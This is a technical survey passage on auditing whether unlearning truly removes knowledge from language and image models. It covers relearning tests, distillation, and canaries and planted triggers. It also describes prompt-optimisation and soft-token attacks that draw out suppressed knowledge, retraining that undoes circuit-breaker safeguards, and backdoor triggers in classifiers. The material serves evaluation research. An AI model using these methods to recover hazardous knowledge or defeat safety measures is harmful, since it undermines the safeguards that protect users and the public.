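Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, which made the model useless. Retraining still brought back most of the dates it was supposed to have forgotten. This suggests that the need to protect the model's other knowledge doesn't fully explain why the methods failed to remove the dates.

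### Random birthdays

The fourth set consisted of randomly generated names and birth years. No model could know these in advance, so Deeb and Roger first added them by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and random incorrect answers were both below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, guessing would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so these two methods seem to have removed most of the information.

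A control supports this reading. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and retrained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, or 49 correct answers out of 157, about ten more than expected from guessing. They took the highest score from several training settings, which favours lucky results, so the extra ten answers probably don't mean that T taught the model anything about V.

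Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays are easier to remove because fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which unlearning can then reverse. If so, an auditor who plants invented facts in a finished model may find that unlearning works well on them and wrongly conclude that it also works on what the model learned in pretraining. TOFU has this weakness, because its 200 authors are added through fine-tuning. Facts planted during pretraining should be a fairer test, provided they are chosen at random.

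The evidence for this is limited, though, because it comes from one set of facts, and an earlier version of that set gave the opposite result. In that version, a few names mistakenly appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery largely disappeared for gradient difference and random incorrect answers. They do not explain why a few duplicates made such a difference.

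In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) later ran the same kind of test on random birthdays. Their model, an 8-billion-weight Llama, had scored 99.3% before unlearning.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on T |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 23.5% | 87.2% |
| RMU | 36.3% | 88.5% |
| Random incorrect answers | 61.7% | 73.8% |
| Gradient difference | 64.9% | 80.2% |
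| NPO | 71.3% | 78.3% |
| Guo and colleagues' own method | 36.9% | 43.9% |

In this experiment, gradient difference and random incorrect answers had not made the model forget much, so there was less hidden knowledge for retraining to uncover. Their high final scores therefore need not contradict Deeb and Roger. Gradient ascent did bring the model down to guessing, but retraining took it back up to 87.2%, so unlearning can merely suppress late-planted facts too.

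Late-planted facts are therefore more useful to an auditor for catching a bad method than for approving a good one. They should be easy to remove, so if a method only hides them, there's little reason to trust it with harder facts. Removing them successfully is much weaker evidence that the method would also work on harder facts.

### Can the test find knowledge that is certainly there?

A relearning test might recover nothing because the test is weak. To check theirs, Deeb and Roger built a model they knew still held the facts. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of the network's layers, until it scored 98%. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Since the first half didn't change, the information still had to be there.

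They also made the hiding as selective as they could. The model had to lose the chosen birthdays while keeping other people's, so it couldn't simply block all birthdays. After unlearning, it scored 35% on the birthdays it was meant to forget and 82% on the ones it was meant to keep. Retraining on T raised the 35% to 83%, so the test recovered essentially all the hidden knowledge. Retraining also recovered knowledge from a model protected with RepNoise, a technique meant to make retraining harder.

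These checks don't cover every kind of hiding. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method might hide each fact in a separate part of the model. Undoing the change for the facts in T would then leave those in V hidden, so the auditor would fail to recover them even though they were still in the model.

The test also doesn't work for skills. Nobody can divide the ability to program into independent facts, because practice on one half of the exercises helps with the other half. The songwriter has the same problem if her complaint is about her style rather than particular lyrics. Even independent facts are hard to find. Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of 3,260 WMDP questions, though they think most of those they dropped would have been fine.

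In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a study from the AI company Reflection, Proud and Fram (2026) tested whether a model could relearn a skill. They weakened its ability to write working Perl programs while largely preserving its Python and Bash. In all five runs where they edited only a single layer, the model met their limits on side effects, but it regained at least half of the lost performance after training on eight examples. A model that still writes Python has a head start in relearning Perl, and the study had no comparison model that had never been taught Perl. But eight examples are too few to teach much programming, so the edits more likely suppressed the skill than removed it.

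Proud and Fram count a failed recovery as evidence only if the same retraining can undo a strong unlearning method used for comparison. When their retraining failed to restore half of what an RMU model had lost, they didn't use it to test a newer method.

In another experiment, they edited the features inside a model that seemed to represent a chosen topic, and the edited models resisted recovery. So did several models with the same edit applied to randomly chosen features, even though those models had initially forgotten less. The resistance may therefore have come from the kind of edit rather than from finding the right knowledge. They also checked that the edited models could still learn, since a model too damaged to learn anything would pass every relearning test. The edited models learned five of eight new invented facts, compared with six for the original.

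The number format in which an auditor saves the retrained model can also affect the result. Training software usually works with 32-bit numbers, while developers release models in 16-bit form, and rounding removes any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In Proud and Fram's gentlest retraining, 82% of the recovered Perl ability was missing when they ran the model in 16-bit form. With stronger retraining, almost all of it remained. So an auditor who retrained too gently and tested only the rounded copy could miss knowledge that was there.

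### Models that never saw the material

Another way to get a baseline is to train a model without the material and see how quickly it learns that material afterward. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, using biology as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They trained one model on all the data. For others, they first removed documents containing terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

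O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text. The models were still substantially resistant to learning it. The researchers reported that this was more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after training could withstand.

A second experiment distinguishes missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering had kept the facts out of the weights without preventing the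 models from understanding them.

Rosati and colleagues dispute that the missing information explains the slow relearning. They ran a much shorter test of 293 steps on the same models. On the questions used for training, the unfiltered model reached 68.9% and the filtered one 58.5%. When they rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form, it reached 69.3%. They conclude that filtering may give little or no protection of its own.

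This goes further than their figures support. Accuracy on the training questions partly reflects how fast a model memorises them. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%. With only three runs of each, that gap could be real or due to chance. The results after 293 steps also can't establish what would happen over 10,000.

In the reverse experiment, which is more useful to an auditor, Rosati and colleagues rewrote the *unfiltered* model's weights so that it learned more slowly. It then took 225 steps to reach 60% on the training questions, up from 125, while the unmodified filtered model took 150. Judged by speed, the unfiltered model would seem to have less knowledge than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the material.

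A model can even learn a subject more slowly than one that was never trained on it. *DETER* (2026) suppresses learning of a subject during pretraining, then counts how many tokens of text from PubMed, a database of medical research, the model needs to catch up with one trained on unfiltered data. The subject turns out to be harder to teach after this than after filtering alone. That may be a good safeguard, but it means that relearning speed no longer measures what such a model knows.

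### Copying the answers into a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model's outputs can reveal very little about its weights. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two models' outputs were nearly identical on both languages. The bilingual model would then appear to have unlearned Korean on any test that compares outputs.

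Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. They repeated the experiment with a model that started from random weights and had also learned to imitate the English-only one. That model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So three models with nearly the same outputs differed in what their weights held, and retraining exposed the difference. This is a serious problem for TOFU's forget quality metric, which compares the probabilities that two models give to answers.

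The experiment also suggests a way to remove knowledge. Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a new model with random weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs. This kind of training is called distillation, and developers already use it to make cheaper versions of large models. The new model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it mostly doesn't pick up knowledge that never appears in them. In some trials, it relearned the removed knowledge nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

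Distillation into a blank model takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly randomising the unlearned model's weights and then repairing the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance to relearning of a model trained on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. In a more realistic trial on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, it also slowed relearning, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. They attribute the drop to the short distillation, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. The results are encouraging, but they come from small models, and the language and arithmetic trials used only 500 steps of retraining.

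### Methods built to resist relearning

Several groups have tried to get the same resistance from unlearning alone. The strongest result comes from Xiao and colleagues, who used the T and V test on knowledge from pretraining, where earlier methods had failed. Their method avoids the few shared directions in which retraining easily reverses changes, and changes the model in less prominent directions instead. The table compares RMU with the best combination that includes the new method, by accuracy on four-option questions for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

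| Facts | Before unlearning | RMU, unlearned | RMU, retrained | New combination, unlearned | New combination, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

After retraining, the new combination scores about as low as Deeb and Roger's control, which was never trained on the birthdays. The model lost little general knowledge. The same retraining restored most of what RMU had suppressed, so its failure here meets Proud and Fram's condition. This is the best evidence so far that unlearning can come close to removing knowledge learned in pretraining. It isn't proof, because Xiao and colleagues designed the method with this kind of retraining in mind, and another kind might recover the knowledge.

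Two other studies compare their methods with a retain-only model. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained on a random tenth of the forget set, and its best variant stayed close to the retain-only model throughout. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained on the forget set itself. Models unlearned with its method regained the knowledge more slowly than those unlearned with older methods, but faster than the retain-only model learned it.

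Most of these figures come from the people who invented the methods, and outsiders tend to get worse results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026, first circulated in 2025) notes that inventors of defences added after pretraining often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the best result under outside testing was only several hundred steps. The units differ, since one step usually covers several examples. At the 16 examples per step that O'Brien and colleagues used, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples, which is in line with the claims of thousands but well short of tens of thousands.

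## False alarms: tests that put the knowledge into the model

A weak test can miss knowledge that is still in a model, but an auditor who searches hard enough for an answer may supply it during the search. A developer that had removed the knowledge would then fail the test. Feng and colleagues looked for this error in two common kinds of test, optimised prompts and retraining, and found signs of it in both.

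### How much a prompt can carry

Software builds an optimised prompt by starting from an arbitrary string of tokens and swapping them one at a time, keeping the swaps that make the unlearned model more likely to answer some sample questions correctly. The version that Feng and colleagues studied, Enhanced GCG, also favours strings that bring the model's internal activity closer to that of the original model. The auditor then puts the finished string, which usually looks like gibberish, in front of every test question.

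Jakub Łucki and colleagues had built such strings, each 100 tokens long, from fewer than ten sample questions. With one in place, an unlearned model scored nearly 55% on the biology part of WMDP. Feng and colleagues worked out whether the string could simply have contained the answers. Picking one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so 55% of about 1,300 answers comes to

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

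The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each token in the string can carry log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, and the whole string can carry

100 × 15 ≈ 1,500 bits

The string therefore has room for every answer the model got right. It would have to hold only 40% of the answers, or 1,040 bits, for the model to reach 55%, because guessing would get a quarter of the remaining questions right.

But the string didn't necessarily contain the answers just because it had room for them. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, and it's hard to see how it could have got the other 1,290 or so from those. The search might have picked up something from the original model, which still had the knowledge. Feng and colleagues call their measures of injected information "relatively heuristic".

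They also trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on the WMDP biology questions until it had overfitted to them, and optimised a string on that copy using seven questions. When they tried the string on a copy without the extra training, that copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although its weights had not changed.

Feng and colleagues conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. The string may instead have helped the ordinary copy use biology it already knew, for instance by making it better at multiple choice. Testing a string optimised on a copy that had not memorised the answers would help to distinguish the two explanations. Until someone does that, an auditor who sees a 14-point jump in an unlearned model can't safely attribute it to failed unlearning.

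### Learning about people the model never met

Feng and colleagues tested retraining with a multiple-choice version of TOFU, which has ten questions on each of the 200 invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so could not have known about any of them. After training on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, the model scored significantly better on others, even though facts about one invented author should not help it answer questions about another.

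Feng and colleagues attribute this to "spurious correlations" in the benchmark. For example, a model can often guess an author's birthplace from their name, and the wrong options may share giveaways. The model may also have become better at multiple-choice questions in general. Whatever the cause, retraining a model on the authors it should remember can raise its score on the authors it should forget, even if nothing about the forgotten authors is left in the weights. Random birthdays largely avoid this problem, which is why Deeb and Roger's never-trained model reached only 31.2% after retraining.

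### The format of the question

With an optimised prompt, one unlearned model scored 53.9% when it had to choose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. Writing an answer is harder for any model, so the lower score doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone. But the gap suggests that the prompt mainly helped the model choose letters. Some of Shone and Dunlap's models showed the opposite pattern, failing when they had to choose a letter but not when they had to write the answer, so an auditor who uses only one format risks both false alarms and misses.

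The format of the retraining data matters too. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model using multiple-choice questions and another using ordinary documents, then retrained each on both formats. Knowledge tended to return after fewer examples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format.

In a third experiment, they measured how short a prompt could be and still produce the right answer. When the models had to choose a letter, both NPO and RMU seemed to have slightly reduced the model's knowledge. When the models had to write out the answer, the NPO model tended to succeed more often than the model before unlearning.

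Feng and colleagues propose two principles for future tests:

1. *Minimal information injection*: a test should not add information to the unlearned model.
2. *Downstream task awareness*: a test should cover the ways in which people will actually use the model.

They want testers to work within a stated "injection budget" and to report leakage separately for each format. They tried only a few unlearning methods on academic benchmarks, which shows that these errors happen but not how often.

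The first principle has a drawback, because tests that add little to the model may also find little. In an artificial test reported in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), retraining on gibberish brought back the unlearned content 9% of the time, compared with 0% without retraining. Retraining on English women's names brought it back 20% of the time, and retraining on the most closely related text brought it back every time. An auditor who allowed only gibberish would have missed most of the remaining content.

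An injection budget also needs a unit. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting the useful information that a model absorbs in training:

EDL = (sum of the losses on the n training answers, each taken just before the model trains on it) − n × (average loss of the finished model on new examples)

If the losses use base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to real models, reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. This difference could eventually help auditors tell whether a test brought out an ability or taught it, but the experiments cover tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, so they don't yet provide a threshold for forgotten facts.

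### Drawing out answers that were never there

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested a more powerful kind of prompt. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. An auditor with the weights can skip the tokens and adjust these numbers directly. A list adjusted this way is called a soft token, and it gives the auditor far more freedom than choosing from a vocabulary.

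The researchers used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and Llama 3 with 8 billion. For each TOFU question, software adjusted the soft tokens to make the model produce the right answer, and added more tokens if that failed. If unlearning had worked, the unlearned models should have needed more soft tokens than the models that still knew the answers.

| Model | Soft tokens needed, Llama 2 | Soft tokens needed, Llama 3 |
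|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on TOFU, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the number needed varied a lot from question to question, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. Llama 3 came out after TOFU, so it may have seen some of the benchmark in its original training. Llama 2 came out before TOFU and cannot have seen it, yet it produced the answers just as easily without any training on them.

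Chen and colleagues then tried to make the models produce random strings of letters, digits and symbols, which no model could have learned. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. With 94 possible characters, each one carries about 6.6 bits, so the single soft token supplied almost 1,000 bits.

This works because adjusting a soft token is a form of training. Developers use the same technique, called prompt tuning, to adapt a model to a new task without changing its weights. The software also needs the target answer from the start, so an auditor who uses this test is in effect giving the model the answer and checking that it can repeat it.

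### Why such a test cannot separate guilt from innocence

How much a positive result should change an auditor's mind depends on how often the test gives one in each case:

odds after the test = odds before × P(positive | knowledge is there) ÷ P(positive | knowledge is gone)

Suppose the auditor starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the model holds the fact. If a test gets the answer from 90% of models that hold the fact and 30% of those that don't, a positive result moves the odds to 3 to 1. The soft-token test gets the answer from practically every model, whether or not it holds the fact, so a positive result leaves the odds at about 1 to 1.

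The second probability is the false alarm rate. An auditor can't measure it from the suspect facts alone, because it is unclear whether the model still holds them. The auditor has to run the same test where the knowledge is known to be absent.

### Counting only the excess

An auditor can check whether a test is putting the knowledge into the model in two ways. One is to ask the unlearned model about never-trained controls, which are invented facts of the same kind that the developer kept out of the training data. The other is to run the test on a retain-only model, using the same questions about the forget set. In both cases, the auditor gives the control the same treatment as the facts or model being tested, including the same amount of optimisation or retraining, and counts only the difference between their results.

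Never-trained controls are cheaper than a retain-only model because they don't require training a second model. They are also tested on the same damaged or altered weights as the forgotten facts. But they must be as easy to guess as the forgotten facts, so an auditor should draw both at random from one pool. A retain-only model avoids that problem because it is tested on the same questions.

Suppose two developers each train a model on profiles of 400 invented people and then make it unlearn them. An auditor holds back another 400 profiles from the same pool as controls. The auditor retrains each model on a third group of profiles and asks four-option questions about where people live. Both models scored 94% on this test before unlearning. Some names are clues to a country, so retraining makes the models better at guessing.

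| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Score expected from guessing blindly | 25% | 25% |
| Forgotten people | 54% | 71% |
| Never-trained people | 52% | 53% |
| Excess | 2 points | 18 points |

Both models score far above 25%, so both developers fail on raw scores alone. But the first model does almost as well on people who were never in its training data. With 400 questions in each group, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so its 2-point excess could easily be due to chance. The second developer's excess is more than five standard errors, and it can't be an effect of the test itself.

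The auditor can also estimate how much of the knowledge is left. Let B be the score before unlearning, U the score on the forgotten people and C the score on the never-trained people. If the model still holds a share s of the facts and has completely lost the rest, then U = s·B + (1 − s)·C, which gives

s = (U − C) ÷ (B − C)

For the second developer, s = (71 − 53) ÷ (94 − 53), or about 44%. For the first, it is 2 ÷ 42, or about 5%, but given the standard error, the true share could be zero or well over 10%.

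### The correction in real experiments

Researchers who work on image classifiers already make this kind of comparison, partly because those models take little compute to retrain. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tested models that had unlearned one class of picture, such as horses. They retrained only the final layer, on artificial data, and measured how well each model could recognise the class again.

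On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the test raised the score of a control model that had never seen the missing class from 0% to 32.7% on average. A model unlearned by further training on the retained classes reached 32.0%, no better on average than the control, so its raw score alone doesn't show that unlearning failed. Another unlearning method, Bad Teacher, reached 96.2%, far more than the test could account for. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, even the control reached 46.7%.

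Averages can hide individual failures, though. Dehghani and colleagues also compared the models class by class, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines recovery of the missing class with accuracy on the others. For at least one CIFAR-10 class, the model that averaged 32.0% scored 0.18 higher than its control. An auditor checking a claim about one person would need to look for cases like this.

In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) give an example where the correction barely lowers the raw score. They planted a backdoor in an image classifier by training it to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a picture contained a hidden trigger. They then edited the last layer, and the trigger seemed to have largely stopped working. One more training step, on 120 clean pictures and 8 with the trigger, brought the trigger's success rate back to between 76% and 100%, depending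 on the type of trigger. In a model that had never had the backdoor, the success rate stayed at 1% to 2% after the same step, so the test had not taught the trigger from scratch.

A single retain-only model may be unusual by chance, so Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten to establish a normal range for six measurements of a model's internal activity. To check for false alarms, they tested an eleventh model that had never seen the forgotten class. It passed on five measurements and was inconclusive on the sixth. They treat a result outside the range as evidence against the unlearning, but don't treat a result inside it as proof of complete forgetting.

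### What the correction cannot fix

Subtracting the controls' score removes false alarms, but it doesn't make every test informative. With soft tokens, the forgotten facts and the controls would both score close to 100%, so the difference would be near zero even if the developer had removed nothing. The controls need to score well below what a model that still had the knowledge would score on the forgotten facts.

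The correction can also fail when other facts imply the forgotten one. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines *deep* unlearning as removing enough that nobody can deduce the target from what the model retains. If a model forgets who Anna's grandmother is but still knows who Anna's mother is and who that woman's mother is, the unlearning was superficial.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model that appeared to have forgotten that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. But the model still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the complex's owner. A second language model could infer the missing fact from these related ones.

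The two kinds of control give different results here. A retain-only model can make the same deduction as the unlearned one, so the excess is close to zero. That is the right result if the developer claimed to have removed the data's influence, but it would wrongly clear a developer that claimed the knowledge was gone. With never-trained controls, a developer that had removed every trace of the document would appear to have failed. Nothing else in the training data implies an invented fact chosen at random, so the controls stay near the guessing rate while the real fact scores well above it.

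Ilse Marek's home town is a fact of this kind, because the wedding notice and the running-club page together point to Visby. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes working backwards from the target to find which supporting facts to remove as well. For Ilse, that could mean making the model forget her husband's home town, even though he never asked for that.

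## Planting facts at random before training

The safest way to get never-trained controls that match the forgotten facts is to let chance decide, before training, which facts the model will see:

1. Invent several hundred people, and draw each one's home town at random from a list.
2. Toss a coin for each person. Put the profiles that come up heads into the training data and keep the rest out.
3. After training, check that the model has learned where the "heads" people live.
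4. Have the developer unlearn those profiles.
5. Question the model about everyone, and use its answers to guess how each coin landed.

If the developer has removed the profiles completely, the finished model doesn't depend on the coin flips, and nobody can guess them correctly more than half the time except by luck. If somebody can reliably do better, some trace of the profiles is still in the model.

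The towns are chosen at random, so the model can't work them out from the rest of its training data. A coin flip decides which people are planted and which are controls, so the only systematic difference between the two groups is whether the model trained on them.

### Why the coin matters more than the choice of facts

If an auditor plants the most memorable facts and keeps the duller ones as controls, the model might score higher on the planted facts even if it had never seen any of them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that choosing controls after training causes the same problem. People who suspect that a model trained on their news article often use articles published after the model's training data ended as controls. But later articles mention later events, so the model can predict the older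 article better even if it never trained on it.

Zhang and colleagues also show that a random draw can fail if the planted fact spreads. If J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name from a list on which "Leo Osborne" and "Harry Potter" were equally likely, a model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews and encyclopedia articles that mention him. They therefore recommend planting something nobody would repeat, such as a random string hidden in a web page's code.

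With a random draw and no spreading, the false alarm rate follows from simple counting. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article. Later, it calculates the model's loss on every possible number in that position and sorts the results from lowest to highest. If the real number is among the k lowest, the newspaper concludes that the model trained on it. For a model that did not,

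P(false alarm) ≤ k ÷ N

where N is the number of possibilities, here a billion. Whatever the model's quirks, at most k numbers can be among its k lowest. The newspaper drew its number without regard to the model, so it had at most a k in N chance of drawing one of them. Setting k to ten million keeps the false alarm rate at 1%, and nobody has to train a second model to find this out.

An auditor can still choose facts that are hard to forget, then toss a coin to decide which of them to plant. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), Naderloui, Yan and colleagues criticise evaluations that test only typical training items, because most of these are easy to protect. They looked for vulnerable items instead. After a method based on gradient ascent had unlearned short word sequences, they could identify up to 54% of these sequences while wrongly flagging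 only 1% of sequences that the model had never seen.

### From canaries to hidden triggers

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced this kind of planting in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). They inserted sentences such as "my credit card number is", followed by nine random digits, into a language model's training data. They called these sentences canaries, and measured how well the model had memorised one by its exposure:

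exposure = log₂ N − log₂ (rank of the real number)

A canary that ranks first among a billion has an exposure of about 30 bits. A canary the model never trained on is equally likely to rank in either half of the list, so its median exposure is about 1 bit.

Researchers soon used canaries to test unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), fine-tuning alone did not remove them from a language model. *Forgetting Private Textual Sequences in Language Models via Leave-One-Out Ensemble* (2023) gave each of 100 simulated users a random five-word canary, inserted each canary 100 times and compared several ways of deleting them.

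Canaries that all start with the same words can mislead an auditor, according to *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024). Making one of them less probable may also make the shared opening less probable, and with it all the other canaries, so unlearning looks more effective than it is. An auditor could detect this with never-trained controls that have the same opening, because their probability would fall too. That would show that the method had suppressed the shared opening, and the auditor would need a relearning test to find out whether the facts were still there.

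*Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) lets ordinary users do the planting. A company trains a classifier on data from many users, some of whom mark their own data before handing it over. For pictures, a user randomly picks four pixels as a hidden trigger and a target label. The user then adds the trigger to, say, half the pictures and gives them the target label. A model trained on these pictures learns to predict that label whenever the trigger is present. After asking the company to delete the data, the user submits new pictures with the trigger and checks whether the model still predicts the target label.

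A trigger doesn't work every time, and a model that never saw it will sometimes give the target label by chance. Let p be the probability of getting the target label if the data is still in the model, and q the probability if the company has deleted it. The user can estimate p before requesting deletion, and q by trying a second trigger that the company never received. The user then sends n pictures and accuses the company if the number of target labels reaches a set threshold. There are two possible errors:

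- α, the false alarm rate, is the probability of accusing a company that deleted the data.
- β, the miss rate, is the probability of clearing a company that did not.

With n = 5, p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, requiring at least three target labels for an accusation gives an α of 0.9% and a β of 5.8%. Requiring only two raises α to 8.1% and lowers β to 0.7%. Changing the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, while sending more pictures can lower both.

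Sommer and colleagues calculated the miss rate for 30 pictures, with α held to at most one in a thousand. They also tried three published defences that a dishonest company might use to remove triggers. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Company's defence | Trigger works, data kept (p) | Trigger works, data deleted (q) | Miss rate (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 7.8% | 4 in 10²⁴ |
| Neural Cleanse | 75.9% | 11.0% | 1.4 in 10 million |
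| Neural Attention Distillation | 74.9% | 9.6% | 2.9 in 10 million |
| SPECTRE | 59.4% | 7.3% | 2.8 in 10,000 |

The tiny miss rates depend on the 30 answers being independent and on the company not knowing who is asking. A company that can recognise the user can send that user's questions to a different model. In most of these experiments, the "deleted" users had never been in the training data, so the results show that Athena can distinguish users the model was trained on from users it wasn't, but not how well it works after approximate unlearning.

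Athena detects only the trigger, so a company could pass the test by breaking the link between the four pixels and the label while keeping everything else it learned from the user's pictures. The trigger can also stop working without being erased; in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, one more training step revived it. Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, add that marks may fade when a company later fine-tunes or prunes its model, and that they only cover data somebody marked in advance.

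### What ε promises

Athena gives a verdict on one company's deletion. Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee, which an auditor can also test with planted facts. A method is ε-certified if, for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retain-only model is in S)

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The retain-only model can come from a suitable reference procedure instead of the developer's ordinary training. Many guarantees also add a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side. With ε = 0 and no allowance, this is exact unlearning.

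Consider a single planted fact. A fair coin decides whether an auditor receives a model that has unlearned the fact or a retain-only model that never saw it. Whatever the auditor observes, it is at most e^ε times as likely under one case as under the other. Both cases were equally likely at the start, so after the observation neither can have a probability above

e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

That is therefore the highest accuracy any guesser can achieve. It is 50% for ε = 0, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5. A guesser's true accuracy also sets a minimum for ε. If that accuracy is 75%, then e^ε must be at least 3, so ε is at least ln 3, or about 1.1, and a developer who claimed ε = 0.5 would be wrong.

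An auditor who guesses right in 75 of 100 independent trials can be 95% confident only that the true accuracy, meaning the accuracy over endless such trials, is above about 67%. That puts ε at 0.7 or more.

Looking at a test's two error rates separately can be more informative than looking at its accuracy. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) explains that the share of real cases a test catches, divided by its false alarm rate, can't exceed e^ε. If a test catches 54% of real cases with a 1% false alarm rate, the ratio is 54, which implies an ε of at least about 4. The same test's accuracy is 76.5%, which implies an ε of at least about 1.2.

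### The July 2026 audit

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, turned this reasoning into a test for many items at once. They used existing pictures and text instead of invented facts, but they decided at random what went into training. First they divided the possible forget data into m batches. Each run then had five steps:

1. Draw a random sign vector, which is a list of m plus and minus signs with half of each. Batches marked plus join the retain set, and batches marked minus stay out.
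2. Train a model on the result.
3. Unlearn the plus batches.
4. Use the unlearned model to guess some of the signs. The auditor makes r guesses, half plus and half minus, and abstains on the other batches.
5. Count the correct guesses. This is the overlap score, and luck alone gives an average of r/2.

The auditor knows the training and unlearning procedures, the model's starting weights and the order of the data. It first runs the whole process many times with sign vectors it knows, to learn how confident an unlearned model tends to be about an item it trained on and about one it never saw. In the real runs, the auditor guesses "plus" for the batches that look most like trained ones and "minus" for those that look least like them.

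The one-fact formula doesn't carry over to this test, because certified unlearning protects the whole forget set with a single ε. For m batches, let M be the number of possible sign vectors. Whatever the auditor sees, the probability of any particular vector is at most

e^(2ε) ÷ (e^(2ε) + M − 1)

With two possible vectors, this has the same form as the one-fact formula, except for the 2. The 2 appears because every vector leads to a model that has gone through unlearning, and each such model can differ from a retain-only model by up to ε, so two of them can differ from each other by up to 2ε.

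If ten of 20 facts are planted and ten are left out, there are 184,756 possible vectors. With ε = 0.55, e^(2ε) is about 3, so an auditor can name the entire vector at most about three times as often as chance would, or about once in 62,000 attempts. An auditor who got each fact right 75% of the time, roughly independently, would name all 20 about once in 315 attempts. So 75% accuracy is compatible with ε = 0.55 for a single fact, but is far higher than ε = 0.55 allows across all 20.

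The auditor doesn't have to guess the entire vector correctly. Sarmasarkar and colleagues count how many vectors agree with the guesses in exactly u places and multiply that count by the formula above to get an upper limit on the probability of an overlap score of u. They then rule out the values of ε that would make the observed average score less than 5% likely. The largest value they rule out is the lower bound on ε.

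### Why one training run is rarely enough

The auditor uses some of the runs to learn how to guess. Other runs make it less likely that a good score is due to luck, which matters most when there are few batches. With six batches there are only 20 possible sign vectors, so blind guessing gets all six signs right in 5% of runs, and even a perfect score in one run would be weak evidence. Separate runs are also independent, unlike the guesses within a run, which come from the same model.

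For methods without a guarantee, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 50 practice runs and 10 real ones. For a method with a guarantee, they used 50 practice runs for each of the 20 sign vectors and then 100 real runs, 1,100 in total. Training a model 1,100 times for an audit is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

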